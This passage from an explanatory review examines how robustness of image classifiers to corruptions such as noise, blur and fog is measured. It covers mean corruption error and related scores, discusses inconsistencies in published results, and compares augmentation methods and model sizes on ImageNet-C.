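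The ranking can also change when corruptions occur together. Drenkow, Paul and colleagues simulated ten imaging conditions, each with five corruptions whose strengths could influence one another. They applied the conditions to ImageNet photographs and measured how many percentage points of accuracy a network lost when one corruption went from absent to severity 1. The table compares two corruptions, alone and within one of the ten conditions.

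| Network | Impulse noise alone | Pixelation alone | Impulse noise, combined | Pixelation, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29.1 | 12.8 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 12.4 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| Swin-B | 10.8 | 9.4 | 4.9 | 9.1 |

On its own, impulse noise did more damage than pixelation to all three networks. When each was combined with other corruptions, pixelation did more damage to ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B. Each corruption lowers accuracy less in combination, partly because the others had already reduced it, but that doesn't explain the change in order. The combinations were random and don't represent any particular camera, but the results are a good reason not to assume that noise always does the most damage to images with several corruptions.

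### The missing definition

Most of the studies that Drenkow and colleagues reviewed lack a formal definition of robustness, and the few attempts are partial. One paper loosely treats the problem as domain generalisation from a single kind of training data. Another requires a network's internal features for a clean image and its altered copy to be close whenever the two images are close. Hendrycks and Dietterich's average over a set of corruptions is the most relevant attempt, but in practice it gives every corruption equal weight. Most authors assume that performance should not drop when the image changes.

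The reviewers list what these partial definitions leave open. In condensed form, the questions are:

- In which real-world conditions should a model keep its performance?
- Which image changes count?
- How should the strength and the likelihood of a change affect the verdict?
- How much should accuracy on clean images matter?
- What part do the training and test samples play?
- How should a test reflect the consequences of mistakes?

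Which of two networks counts as more robust can depend on the measure. Suppose one network reads 95% of clear signs and 70% of foggy ones, and another reads 75% and 69%. The first is slightly more accurate in fog, but its accuracy drops by 25 percentage points while the second's drops by only 6, so either could be called more robust. The severity of mistakes also matters, because reading an 80 speed-limit sign as 30 makes a car slow down, but reading a 30 sign as 80 could kill someone.

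Choosing how strong to make a corruption is difficult because a strong enough one removes the information anyone would need to answer. *SwordBench* left out severity 5 because the object was often no longer visible. Human performance is one possible reference point. Shen et al. (2025), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, varied corruption strength continuously rather than in five steps and compared networks with people. They found weaknesses that existing benchmarks had missed, and a larger gap between networks and people than earlier work had reported. Human performance provides a sensible limit on what a test can demand, but gives little indication of how often a car will encounter such images.

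Newer benchmarks still differ in how they combine results across corruptions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* scores each model by its worst result across all corruptions at a given severity, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich take an average. A network that handles 14 corruptions well but fails completely on the fifteenth would have a good average but a worst-case score of zero. The paper reports the same findings with either method, but this may not hold for models it didn't test.

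The usual robustness formula doesn't suit captioning, because it counts how often the network's answer equals the correct label, and an image can have many good captions. *VisMoDAl* therefore uses measures of caption quality instead, so whether a network counts as robust also depends on which measure the tester picks.

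## How is robustness scored, and why are published scores hard to compare?

The simplest score is accuracy on the altered images. Drenkow and colleagues reviewed 38 classification studies published up to July 2021, of which 28 reported accuracy, seven reported mean corruption error, two reported a ratio called the robustness score, and one reported the precision of the top answer. Accuracy is easy to understand, but it doesn't account for how severe the alteration is or how well the network does on other images. A score of 60% in thick fog is better than 60% in light fog, and a network may do well in fog only because it does well on everything. The other measures are meant to correct for such differences, but each loses some information.

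### Mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich needed one score for 15 corruptions of unequal difficulty. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that network $f$ misclassifies under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. They add up the errors at the five severities and divide by the same total for AlexNet:

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^5 E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^5 E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

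The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values of $\mathrm{CE}^f_c$, usually multiplied by 100. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower is better. In the 2019 paper, ResNet-50 scores 76.7, so it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet.

That average covers a wide range, from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted-glass blur. It also mixes robustness with general accuracy. ResNet-50's error on clean images is 55% of AlexNet's (23.9% against 43.5%), so its relative advantage is smaller on corrupted images than on clean ones, even though its mCE looks like a clear improvement. SqueezeNet, a small network, is slightly more accurate than AlexNet on clean images but has an mCE of 104.4, partly because it scores 134 on JPEG compression.

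Drenkow and colleagues print a different formula:

$$\sum_{c}\sum_{s=1}^5\frac{E^f_{s,c}}{E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

They leave out the averaging, so AlexNet would score 75 instead of 1, but this doesn't affect rankings. They also divide at each severity before adding, and this can change which network ranks higher. The table shows an invented example with one corruption and two severities.

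| | Error, mild | Error, severe | Average of the ratios | Ratio of the sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Network A | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.563 | 0.667 |
| Network B | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.575 | 0.600 |

Network A scores better than network B on the average of the ratios but worse on the ratio of the sums. With the ratio of the sums, one more misread image worsens the score by the same amount at either severity. With the average of the ratios, it worsens the score twice as much at the mild severity, because the reference makes half as many errors on mild images. That favours network A, which is very good on mild images and poor on severe ones.

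The 2019 original uses the ratio of the sums, as do Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) in *Larger is not Better*, the first version of their survey. The formula in the systematic review is therefore wrong, although the mCE values that Drenkow and colleagues quote come from the published papers and are unaffected. A program based on the review's formula would produce scores that don't match the rest of the literature. The ImageNet-C documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, links to a spreadsheet with the calculation, which is a safer guide.

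### Does it matter that the reference is AlexNet?

The choice of baseline determines how much each corruption counts towards mCE. If AlexNet is the baseline and makes few errors under a corruption, the denominator is small, so each error by another network adds more to its mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong, in which case mCE is the average error. This is true if the baseline only has to provide a scale.

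Suppose network P misreads 45% of noisy images and 30% of blurred ones, and network Q misreads 35% and 40%. Both average 37.5%. A relative score divides each error by a reference network's error on the same type of image, then averages the results, so lower is better. If the reference misreads 90% of noisy images and 50% of blurred ones, P scores 0.55 and Q scores 0.59, so P looks better. If the reference's two errors are swapped, P scores 0.62 and Q scores 0.57, so Q looks better.

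The objection to AlexNet is that it dates from 2012, and there is no reason for its particular weaknesses to set the weights for a modern network. SqueezeNet has similar clean accuracy to AlexNet, but its scores of 134 on JPEG compression and 97 on fog suggest that its weaknesses are different. Using a newer reference network would not address the broader objection from Drenkow and colleagues that mCE gives all corruptions equal weight, regardless of how often they occur or how much harm they do.

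Keeping AlexNet as the reference gives scores from different years the same denominator. Scores and rankings can change with the reference, as they did in the survey by Wang and colleagues. Its first version uses ResNet-18 as the reference and gives ResNet-50 an mCE of 91.17 on ImageNet-C, while the current version uses AlexNet and gives it 67.98. ResNet-50 was slightly ahead of EfficientNet-B2 in the first version (91.17 against 91.62) but is slightly behind it in the current one (67.98 against 66.83).

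The new reference probably can't explain every difference between the versions. In the 2019 results, ResNet-18's errors were 69% to 91% of AlexNet's, depending on the corruption, so the switch should have lowered ResNet-101's score from 87.64 to no less than about 60. The current version gives 56.65. Unless the paper's ResNet-18 was considerably stronger than the 2019 one, something else must also have changed, such as the trained networks or the calculation.

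Using an old reference is therefore less of a problem than using references inconsistently. Authors can avoid most of the inconsistency by publishing the error for each corruption and severity (75 numbers in all), because readers can then apply any reference they like.

Human performance can also serve as the reference. Shen et al. use two indices, one for how closely a network matches human performance and one for how far it exceeds it. Such scores are meaningful outside machine learning, but measuring human performance for every corruption is expensive.

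### Scores that allow for clean accuracy

A network with excellent clean accuracy can have a good mCE even if corruption hurts it badly. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative corruption error, which compares the *increase* in error with AlexNet's increase:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^5\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^5\big(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}.$$

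The inner brackets come from Wang and colleagues. The 2019 paper prints the formula without them, so a reader could subtract the clean error once instead of at each of the five severities. If AlexNet and ResNet-50 averaged 80% and 60% error under some corruption, subtracting their real clean errors at every severity would give 0.99, meaning ResNet-50 deteriorates about as much as AlexNet. Subtracting them only once would give 0.77, which looks like a substantial gain. Only the version with brackets measures how much a network declines, which Hendrycks and Dietterich say is the formula's purpose.

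Relative corruption error and mCE often rank models differently. In the current results of Wang and colleagues, ResNet-50 has a better mCE than DenseNet-121 (67.98 against 72.05) but a worse relative error (98.33 against 93.17). ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images, but its accuracy falls more between clean and corrupted images.

The robustness score is simpler. It is accuracy under corruption $\phi$ divided by clean accuracy:

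$$R^{\phi}=\frac{A_\phi}{A_{\mathrm{clean}}}.$$

Neither measure accounts for the network's accuracy on uncorrupted images. A program that gives every image the same label is right equally often with and without fog, so it gets a perfect robustness score of 1 and a perfect relative corruption error of 0.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use a more careful correction. They ask whether a network does better on a changed test set than other networks with the same clean accuracy. They took 78 standard ImageNet networks and plotted accuracy on the changed test set against clean accuracy. On a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy $x$ with $\log\frac{x}{1-x}$, the points lie close to a straight line for most of their test sets. The line gives $\beta(x)$, the accuracy to expect on the changed test set from a standard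 network with clean accuracy $x$. Effective robustness is the amount by which a network exceeds this expectation:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is clean accuracy and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the changed test set.

Drenkow and colleagues print the last term as $\beta\cdot\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$, a multiplication by a constant, but in the original $\beta$ is a function, which gives different results. Suppose the changed test set halves a standard network's odds of being right. A network with 80% clean accuracy then falls to 66.7% (odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1), and one with 90% falls to 81.8% (9 to 1 becomes 4.5 to 1). Under the original definition, both have zero effective robustness because they are exactly on the trend. A constant multiplier fitted to the 80% network, 0.833, predicts only 75% for the 90% network, so that network's effective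 robustness is wrongly calculated as 6.8 points.

Taori and colleagues use two networks to show why the correction is needed. The first has 80% accuracy on the clean test set and 75% on the changed one, and the second has 90% and 76%. With the halved odds above, the first network's effective robustness is +8.3 points and the second's is −5.8 points, even though the second is more accurate on both test sets.

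Effective robustness can therefore reward a network that nobody should use. A technique may raise $\rho$ while lowering both accuracies, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the direct change in accuracy on the changed test set when a technique turns network $f$ into $f'$:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

Networks trained to resist attacks show why both effective robustness and raw accuracy are necessary. On a test that scores the worst of several nearly identical video frames, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, meaning they were that much more accurate than their low accuracy on clean images would predict. But the ResNet-50 versions were still on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the ordinary network.

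The baseline $\beta$ also depends on the test set and on the networks used to fit it. ImageNet-A, for example, contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while more accurate ones improve steeply, so Taori and colleagues had to fit the line in two pieces. They also warn that expected accuracy on other test sets may depend on factors besides clean accuracy, such as architecture. A value of $\rho$ is hard to interpret unless the paper states which networks were used to fit the baseline.

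### Flip rate and calibration

Accuracy on separate images gives no indication of whether a network's answer flickers as the scene changes slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich test this with ImageNet-P, which turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames, for example by sliding the picture sideways one pixel at a time. Let $a_{i,j}$ be the network's answer for frame $j$ of sequence $i$. If there are $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, each sequence has $n-1$ steps from one frame to the next. The flip probability is the share of all these steps at which the answer changes:

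$$\mathrm{FP}=\frac{\text{number of steps with } a_{i,j}\neq a_{i,j-1}}{m\,(n-1)}.$$

If the predicted label changes three times in a sequence of 31 frames, the flip probability is 3/30, or 0.1. Noisy frames have no natural order, so each is compared with the clean first frame rather than the frame before it. Dividing a model's flip probability by AlexNet's gives its flip rate, and averaging this over the ten types of image change gives the mean flip rate.

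The correct label doesn't appear in this formula, so a network that gives the same wrong answer throughout gets a perfect score. A network that switches from the right label to a wrong one halfway through and stays there has only one flip. A related measure, the top-5 distance, tracks how much a network's five most likely answers change places, and it can rank networks differently. In the current results of Wang and colleagues, MaxViT-L changes its top answer less often than ResNet-152 (24.6 against 36.3, with AlexNet at 100), but its top five answers change places more (85.1 against 62.7).

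Calibration concerns confidence. If a network reports 90% confidence, it should be right about 90% of the time. To calculate the expected calibration error, a tester sorts $n$ answers into groups $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence and compares each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Suppose a network gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 90% and gets 45 right, and gives 40 answers with an average confidence of 60% and gets 24 right. The first group's accuracy is 75%, which is 15 points below its confidence, and the second group's is 60%, which matches its confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so it doesn't show whether the network was overconfident or underconfident. It also doesn't measure accuracy,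 since a network that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence has an ECE of zero.

Networks can rank very differently by calibration than by mCE. Among the 24 networks in the main comparison by Wang and colleagues, VOLO-D5 has the second-best mCE on ImageNet-C but the worst calibration, with 2.28 times AlexNet's calibration error. EdgeNeXt-S, a much smaller network with a mediocre mCE, has the best calibration, with 0.67 times AlexNet's error. Each figure is the average, across corruptions, of the ratio of the network's calibration error to AlexNet's. If AlexNet is very well calibrated under one corruption, that ratio can become large enough to dominate the average.

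### Several scores for one network

ResNet-50 is probably the most common test case in this literature, and its published scores on ImageNet-C still vary widely.

| Reported by | mCE | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Dietterich | 76.7 | AlexNet as reference; 76.1% clean accuracy |
| Wang and colleagues, current version | 67.98 | AlexNet as reference; 80.09% clean accuracy |
| Wang and colleagues, first version | 91.17 | ResNet-18 as reference |

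A value of about 77 is typical of older papers. Drenkow and colleagues quote 76.7 from one study and 77.01 from another.

The gap between 76.7 and 67.98 can't come from the choice of reference, because both scores use AlexNet. The main cause appears to be that the two ResNet-50 models have different weights, the values learned in training. The name "ResNet-50" refers only to the architecture, and the two models' clean accuracies differ by four percentage points on the same test, which would be impossible if their weights were the same.

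A rough calculation suggests that better-trained weights could explain the whole gap. Wang and colleagues report that their ResNet-50 misclassifies 53.6% of corrupted images on average, which together with its mCE of 67.98 implies an average AlexNet error of about 79%. The model's clean error is four percentage points lower than that of the 2019 copy. If its errors on corrupted images were also four points lower, its mCE would be about 72. If they were lower in the same proportion as the clean error, it would be about 64. The reported mCE lies between these estimates, but only running both sets of weights through the same test would rule out other causes, such as a different way of resizing the images.

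Papers can prevent this confusion by naming the weights they use. For example, according to a model description on Hugging Face, the standard ResNet-50 in the corruption ranking of RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses the IMAGENET1K_V1 weights from the torchvision library.

Even identical weights can produce different scores. Many networks contain batch normalisation, a step that rescales internal signals using averages collected during training. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues replaced those averages with ones calculated from the corrupted test images, and ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 62.2 without any further training. This change is larger than the one between the two sets of weights. The technique is legitimate if a system will see many images under the same conditions, and Schneider and colleagues argue that papers should always report the adapted result as well. But the two scores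 measure different things, because the network had no chance to adjust to the corrupted images when it scored 76.7.

The test images can differ too. MMDetection's *Corruption Benchmarking*, the guide to corruption tests in a popular object-detection toolkit, documents modified versions of ImageNet-C's motion blur and snow. Two papers that report results for "snow" on the same photographs may therefore have used different versions of the snow effect.

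These differences matter more as scores get closer together. *LAION-C* (2025), which introduces a harder set of distortions, reports that recent models' scores on ImageNet-era robustness tests are saturating. When the leading models are a point or two apart, changing the weights, the reference or the program that generates snow can easily change their order.

### What papers leave out

Papers often omit details that would let readers correct for many of these differences. Wang and colleagues collected published ImageNet-C results for 25 methods, looking for error on clean images, error on corrupted images and mCE. Only 18 methods have an mCE, and only two, the augmentation methods PRIME and AFA, have all three measures. For the other 23, at least one comparison requires rerunning the experiment.

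Wang and colleagues also found that papers use different reference networks for mCE, or test on only part of a benchmark. The first version of their survey therefore compared methods by plain error rates, which don't depend on a reference network. Medical-imaging studies also use different measures. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig list studies that report accuracy, average corruption error, corruption error of confidence, or normalised or relative versions of corruption error.

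Scores are also hard to compare because models are trained under different conditions. In 18 of the studies that Drenkow and colleagues reviewed, the training data included corruptions, and in 10 of these the training corruptions appeared to match the test corruptions. The remaining studies mostly kept corruptions out of training, so a table of all these results would mix scores on corruptions the models had seen in training with scores on corruptions they had not.

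### Following each image

All the accuracy-based scores above start from totals, which don't show whether the network got the same images right before and after the change. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, keep the two answers for each image together and sort the images into five groups:

- retained correctness ($k$), where both answers are right
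- harmful flips ($h$), where a right answer becomes wrong
- corrections ($r$), where a wrong answer becomes right
- persistent errors ($s$), where the same wrong answer remains
- changed errors ($w$), where one wrong answer replaces another

If $h$ is the share of images a network gets right only when they are clean (harmful flips), $r$ is the share it gets right only after the change (corrections), and $k$ is the share it gets right both times, then clean accuracy is $h+k$, accuracy after the change is $r+k$, and the drop in accuracy is $h-r$. Networks that behave very differently can have the same drop. Suppose two networks each get 80 of 100 images right when clean and 70 when blurred. The first has 10 harmful flips and no corrections, while the second has 25 harmful flips and 15 corrections. Their accuracy, robustness score and effective robustness are identical, but blur breaks two and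 a half times as many correct answers in the second network.

Pairing also affects how far a reader can trust the drop itself. For $N$ independent images, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{h+r-(h-r)^2}{N}},$$

which is 3.0 percentage points for the network with 10 flips and 6.2 for the other. The idea is old. McNemar's test for paired proportions dates from 1947, and Wei and colleagues don't claim to have invented the five groups. They mention two other 2026 papers, on vision-language models, that follow answers in a similar way. One is BENCH-C, and the other, VLM-RobustBench, counts harmful and helpful flips.

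Their own contribution concerns how much pairing information a report has to keep. Many systems act on an answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold, so blur can do harm without changing any label. For example, with a threshold of 80%, a network might get two images right, with confidences of 90% and 60%. After blurring, it gets one right with 60% confidence and the other wrong with 80%. If it still gets the image that had 90% confidence right, the system has lost a correct answer that it used to accept. If it now gets that image wrong, the system accepts a wrong answer where it used to accept a right one. The five group counts are the same in both cases, so even a reader who has them can't tell which case occurred.

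Wei and colleagues prove that one additional count is still useful, the number of images in each class that the network got right in both clean and altered form. Combined with the separate lists of clean and altered predictions, this count gives the tightest possible limits on the share of correct answers that fall below the threshold and on the average loss of confidence among answers that stay correct. Adding the other four counts doesn't tighten either limit, but it can tighten the limits on how many accepted right answers turn into accepted wrong ones.

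Image-level records can also help testers find real failures. Wei and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that other researchers had rephotographed from screens and prints under many camera settings. They applied nine simulated corruptions at two severities to the originals and ranked the images by the average probability that a network still gave to the correct class. Across 44 classifiers, the 20% of images with the lowest averages contained 67% of the failures in mild screen recaptures and 45% of those in mild print recaptures. Ranking by confidence on the clean image instead captured 58% and 36%. The ranking got worse when they swapped the corruption scores between images of the same class, so the benefit came partly from knowing how each image responded. The result applies to one pool of photographs and to fairly mild recaptures, where average accuracy was at least 40%.

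## Do the proposed methods, or larger models, close the gap?

The proposed methods and larger models narrow the gap but don't close it. In studies published up to July 2021, Drenkow and colleagues found no method that kept nearly constant performance across all corruptions and severities. In most cases, accuracy on altered images was still more than 20% below accuracy on clean images. The best pretrained network in a 2024 comparison had a gap of just under 10 percentage points on ImageNet-C. Some of the apparent progress may only reflect training images that resemble the test images.

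### One tactic of each kind

Data augmentation changes the training images. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture, whereas people rely more on shape. A network that recognises cats mainly by their fur does worse when noise or blur destroys the fur's fine pattern. Geirhos and colleagues therefore added copies of the training photographs made by style transfer, which repaints one picture with the textures of another. The cat keeps its outline but loses the texture of its fur, so the network has to learn more about shape. Drenkow and colleagues report that this lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE, its error relative to AlexNet's) from 76.7 to 69.3, about a tenth. The training images included none of the test corruptions.

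Architectural tactics change the network itself. The VOneBlock, for example, is a front end modelled on early vision in primates. It starts with Gabor filters, each of which responds to stripes of a particular width and direction. Training does not alter these filters. The block then imitates two kinds of nerve cell and adds random variation before passing the result to an ordinary network. With this front end, accuracy was still 31.7 percentage points lower on ImageNet-C than on clean images. Removing either the filters for the finest stripes or the random variation made the network more robust to corruptions but less robust to attacks.

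The remaining family changes the training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimise. In adversarial noise training, a noise generator learns which noise does the most harm while the network learns to withstand it. In simplified form, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\max_q\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D,\ \delta\sim q}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $q$ for the distribution that supplies the noise $\delta$, and $L$ for the penalty on a wrong answer. The generator adjusts $q$ to raise the penalty, and the network adjusts $\theta$ to lower it. The noise needs a limit on its strength, because otherwise the generator could simply erase the image.

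With this method, ResNet-50 classified 50.4% of ImageNet-C images correctly, 11.2 points more than with standard training. Its clean accuracy was 76.1%, so a gap of 25.7 points remained. If the standard network had the same clean accuracy, the method closed about 30% of the original gap.

Results since 2021 are somewhat better. Wang and colleagues collected published scores for methods applied to ResNet-50. PRIME, an augmentation method that favours varied image changes, has an error of 23% on clean images and 45% on corrupted ones, a gap of 22 points. RoHL, which discourages abrupt variation in the output of the network's first layer, has the lowest mCE in the collection, 47.9. That would correspond to an error of roughly 38% on corrupted images and a gap of about 15 points, but the collection doesn't include RoHL's error on corrupted images, so it can't be used to check this estimate.

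Wang and colleagues conclude that changes to architecture and training strategy are currently the most effective methods. The evidence for this ranking is weak, because the published results come only from ImageNet-C and many are incomplete.

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as a dominant direction, but its own method is closer to earlier work on repairing the least robust parts of a network. Its measurements under Gaussian noise and fog show that features that withstand corruption become scarcer in deeper layers. If this holds for other networks, protecting only the first layers, as the VOneBlock does, may not be enough.

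### When the training images resemble the test

Of the 18 studies in Drenkow and colleagues' review that trained on corruptions, 10 appeared to test on the same ones. A good score in such a study may show only that the network learned those corruptions.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) show in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that removing the test corruptions from the training data may not be a sufficient remedy. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and tested them on motion blur, which was not used in training. Networks trained with geometric changes, such as shifting the image, still did much better than the ordinary network, while those trained with colour changes did not. This happened because the training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each image, and overlaid copies of a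 shifted image look like a blur.

To measure such resemblances, they took an ordinary network and recorded how its last hidden layer responded to an image before and after a change. The average difference over a sample of images, $f(t)$, describes the change $t$. They then calculated the distance from a corruption to the nearest example that an augmentation method produces:

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|.$$

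Here $A$ is a large sample of augmentations and $c$ ranges over random versions of one corruption. The formula uses the nearest augmentation rather than the average one because a few similar training examples are enough to keep the error low. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

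They tested the measure on 512 augmentation schemes, one for every combination of nine basic image changes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, schemes that came closer to the corruption tended to have lower error on it, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was an exception, possibly because it varies so much between ordinary photographs.

If resemblance explains much of the gain on ImageNet-C, the gain should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues made ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ to test this. Of 30 candidate corruptions, they chose the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, without looking at how the augmentation methods performed on them. They also set the severities so that both sets would be about equally hard for a ResNet-50 with standard training. The new set includes checkerboards, sparkles and several unusual kinds of noise.

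| Training method | What it adds | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ | Gain over standard training, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary augmentation only | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | Combinations of changes chosen by a search | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1, then 2.0 |
| Stylised images | Textures from other pictures | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7, then 1.9 |
| AugMix | Blends of several altered copies | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9, then 5.3 |
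| Patch Gaussian | Noise in square patches | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8, then 1.1 |
| Adversarial noise training | Noise from a learned generator | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3, then 3.8 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | Blends, plus images altered inside a network | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1, then 9.4 |

Every augmentation method lost part of its advantage on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian lost most of it, which makes sense because its training images resemble the noise in ImageNet-C. AugMix kept more than half, probably because it produces a wider range of images. The figures for adversarial noise training and DeepAugment are less exact because those networks came already trained from other papers, which used different settings.

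The new corruptions are apparently not just harder. Five other networks, which owed their robustness mainly to their architecture or to other kinds of training, showed no consistent loss. A vision transformer, for example, improved from 44.5% error to 41.1%. (Transformers divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other.)

Resemblance doesn't explain everything, because networks trained on stylised images, which look like none of the test corruptions, also lost two thirds of their gain. Mintun and colleagues suggest that stylised training may help mainly with fine-grained corruptions, which are less common in the new set.

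The new set is also so small that the choice of corruptions affects the results. Without one noise type and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for standard training, so neither method would appear to help. A low error on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a network will handle a corruption that neither includes.

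The figure of 10 matching studies is therefore a cautious estimate of the problem, since an augmentation can also prepare a network for a corruption with a different name. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four validation corruptions for tuning, but Mintun and colleagues consider them too similar to the test corruptions to show whether a method generalises.

### Popular networks under one protocol

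In their own benchmark, Wang and colleagues tested pretrained networks on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-$\bar{C}$, ImageNet-3DCC and ImageNet-P. Their main comparison covers 24 networks trained only on ImageNet-1k, the standard dataset. A second covers 23 networks that learned from larger datasets, directly or through another network.

The three networks with the best mCE values on ImageNet-C in the main comparison are all transformers, led by MViTv2-L at 41.9. Size alone doesn't explain this, because ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network, has slightly more parameters (adjustable values) than the transformer MaxViT-B but a worse mCE, 52.9 against 46.5. The networks' developers also trained them differently, so architecture may not account for the whole difference.

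Accuracy on corrupted images still falls well short of clean accuracy. MViTv2-L classifies 85.1% of clean images correctly but 67.2% of ImageNet-C images, a gap of about 18 points. ResNet-50's gap in the same comparison is nearly 34 points.

### Does size help?

Wang and colleagues write that large models gain "negligible robustness improvements, considering the increased computational requirements". That sentence claims both that larger networks are hardly more robust and that the improvement isn't worth the computing power. Their own results don't support the two claims equally.

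The table compares a smaller and a larger network from each of several families. The gap is clean accuracy minus accuracy on ImageNet-C, calculated from the published figures.

| Family and pretraining data | Parameters (millions) | mCE | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxViT, ImageNet-1k only | 69 → 212 | 49.1 → 46.0 | 23.0 → 21.1 |
| VOLO, ImageNet-1k only | 86 → 295 | 46.9 → 42.9 | 22.5 → 20.0 |
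| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-21k | 89 → 198 | 47.1 → 47.1 | 22.4 → 23.1 |
| Swin, ImageNet-21k | 50 → 197 | 50.5 → 41.7 | 22.7 → 18.5 |
| BEiTv2, ImageNet-21k | 87 → 304 | 37.5 → 28.6 | 15.3 → 9.6 |
| ViT, ImageNet-21k | 87 → 304 | 61.8 → 39.7 | 26.7 → 15.6 |

The results for MaxViT and ConvNeXt fit the claim that model size has a negligible effect. Tripling MaxViT's size improves it by about three points, and the larger ConvNeXt does no better on corrupted images than the smaller one. But the effect is not negligible for ViT and BEiTv2. The larger ViT makes 36% fewer mistakes on corrupted images than the smaller one, and the larger BEiTv2 makes 24% fewer.

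The discrepancy arises partly because Wang and colleagues also plotted mCE against size for 35 networks to look for a general trend. They found steady improvement up to about 100 million parameters and very little beyond that. Such a plot combines families with different architectures and training methods, so it can hide a strong effect within one family. ViT and BEiTv2 both improve substantially from their smaller versions, which have fewer than 100 million parameters, to their larger ones, which have more.

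The claim about computing requirements is harder to assess. The larger ViT makes 36% fewer mistakes than the smaller one but has 3.5 times as many parameters, and whether that tradeoff is reasonable depends on the use. It may be acceptable for sorting a photo archive overnight but not for a car's computer that has to respond within milliseconds. Parameter counts also don't measure how long a network took to train. A better test would give several methods the same amount of computation and compare the results.

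Knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one, seems to offer an alternative to using a large model. In the second comparison, a distilled BiT-50 network has an mCE of 52.8. An ordinary BiT-50, pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned (trained further) on the standard collection, scores 70.6. Even BiT-152, with 37 times as many parameters, only gets down to 58.9. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that training can matter more than size.

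However, the distilled network is also much more accurate on clean images (82.8%) than the ordinary BiT-50 (73.6%) and BiT-152 (78.3%). Its gap on ImageNet-C is 24.4 points, almost the same as BiT-152's 24.6. Distillation produced a better small network, but most of that network's advantage in mCE comes from general accuracy. The fine-tuned networks are also less accurate on clean images than the ordinary ResNet-50 in the main comparison (80.1%), so they may not show fine-tuning at its best.

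More pretraining data doesn't reliably help either. The larger ViT has an mCE of 39.7 after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, but a similar network pretrained on LAION-2B, a far larger collection of images and captions from the web, has a worse mCE of 48.3. Pretraining on WIT-400M, the collection used to train CLIP, gives 38.7. The networks differ slightly in patch size and probably in training, so we can't use these figures to rank the collections, but they do show that a larger collection can go with a worse result.

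In 2022, Drenkow and colleagues had already questioned whether larger datasets could close the gap. They cite work in which larger datasets improved robustness more than any other method, but a gap remained even with hundreds of millions of images. They worry that rare conditions combine in too many ways for any dataset to cover them all. The later results are compatible with this, though BEiTv2's remaining gap on a fixed benchmark is fairly small.

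### Confidence on corrupted images

On ImageNet-C, 18 of the 24 networks in the main comparison have a larger average calibration error than AlexNet, although three of these are worse by only about 1%.

How calibration error changes with model size differs between families. VOLO's rises from 1.73 times AlexNet's at 86 million parameters to 2.28 times at 295 million, even as its mCE improves. MViTv2's also rises, from 1.01 to 1.45, while MaxViT's stays close to 1 at every size. Designers of a system that uses confidence to decide when to ask a person for help therefore can't assume that a more robust network will be better calibrated.

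### Have models trained on web images already seen the test?

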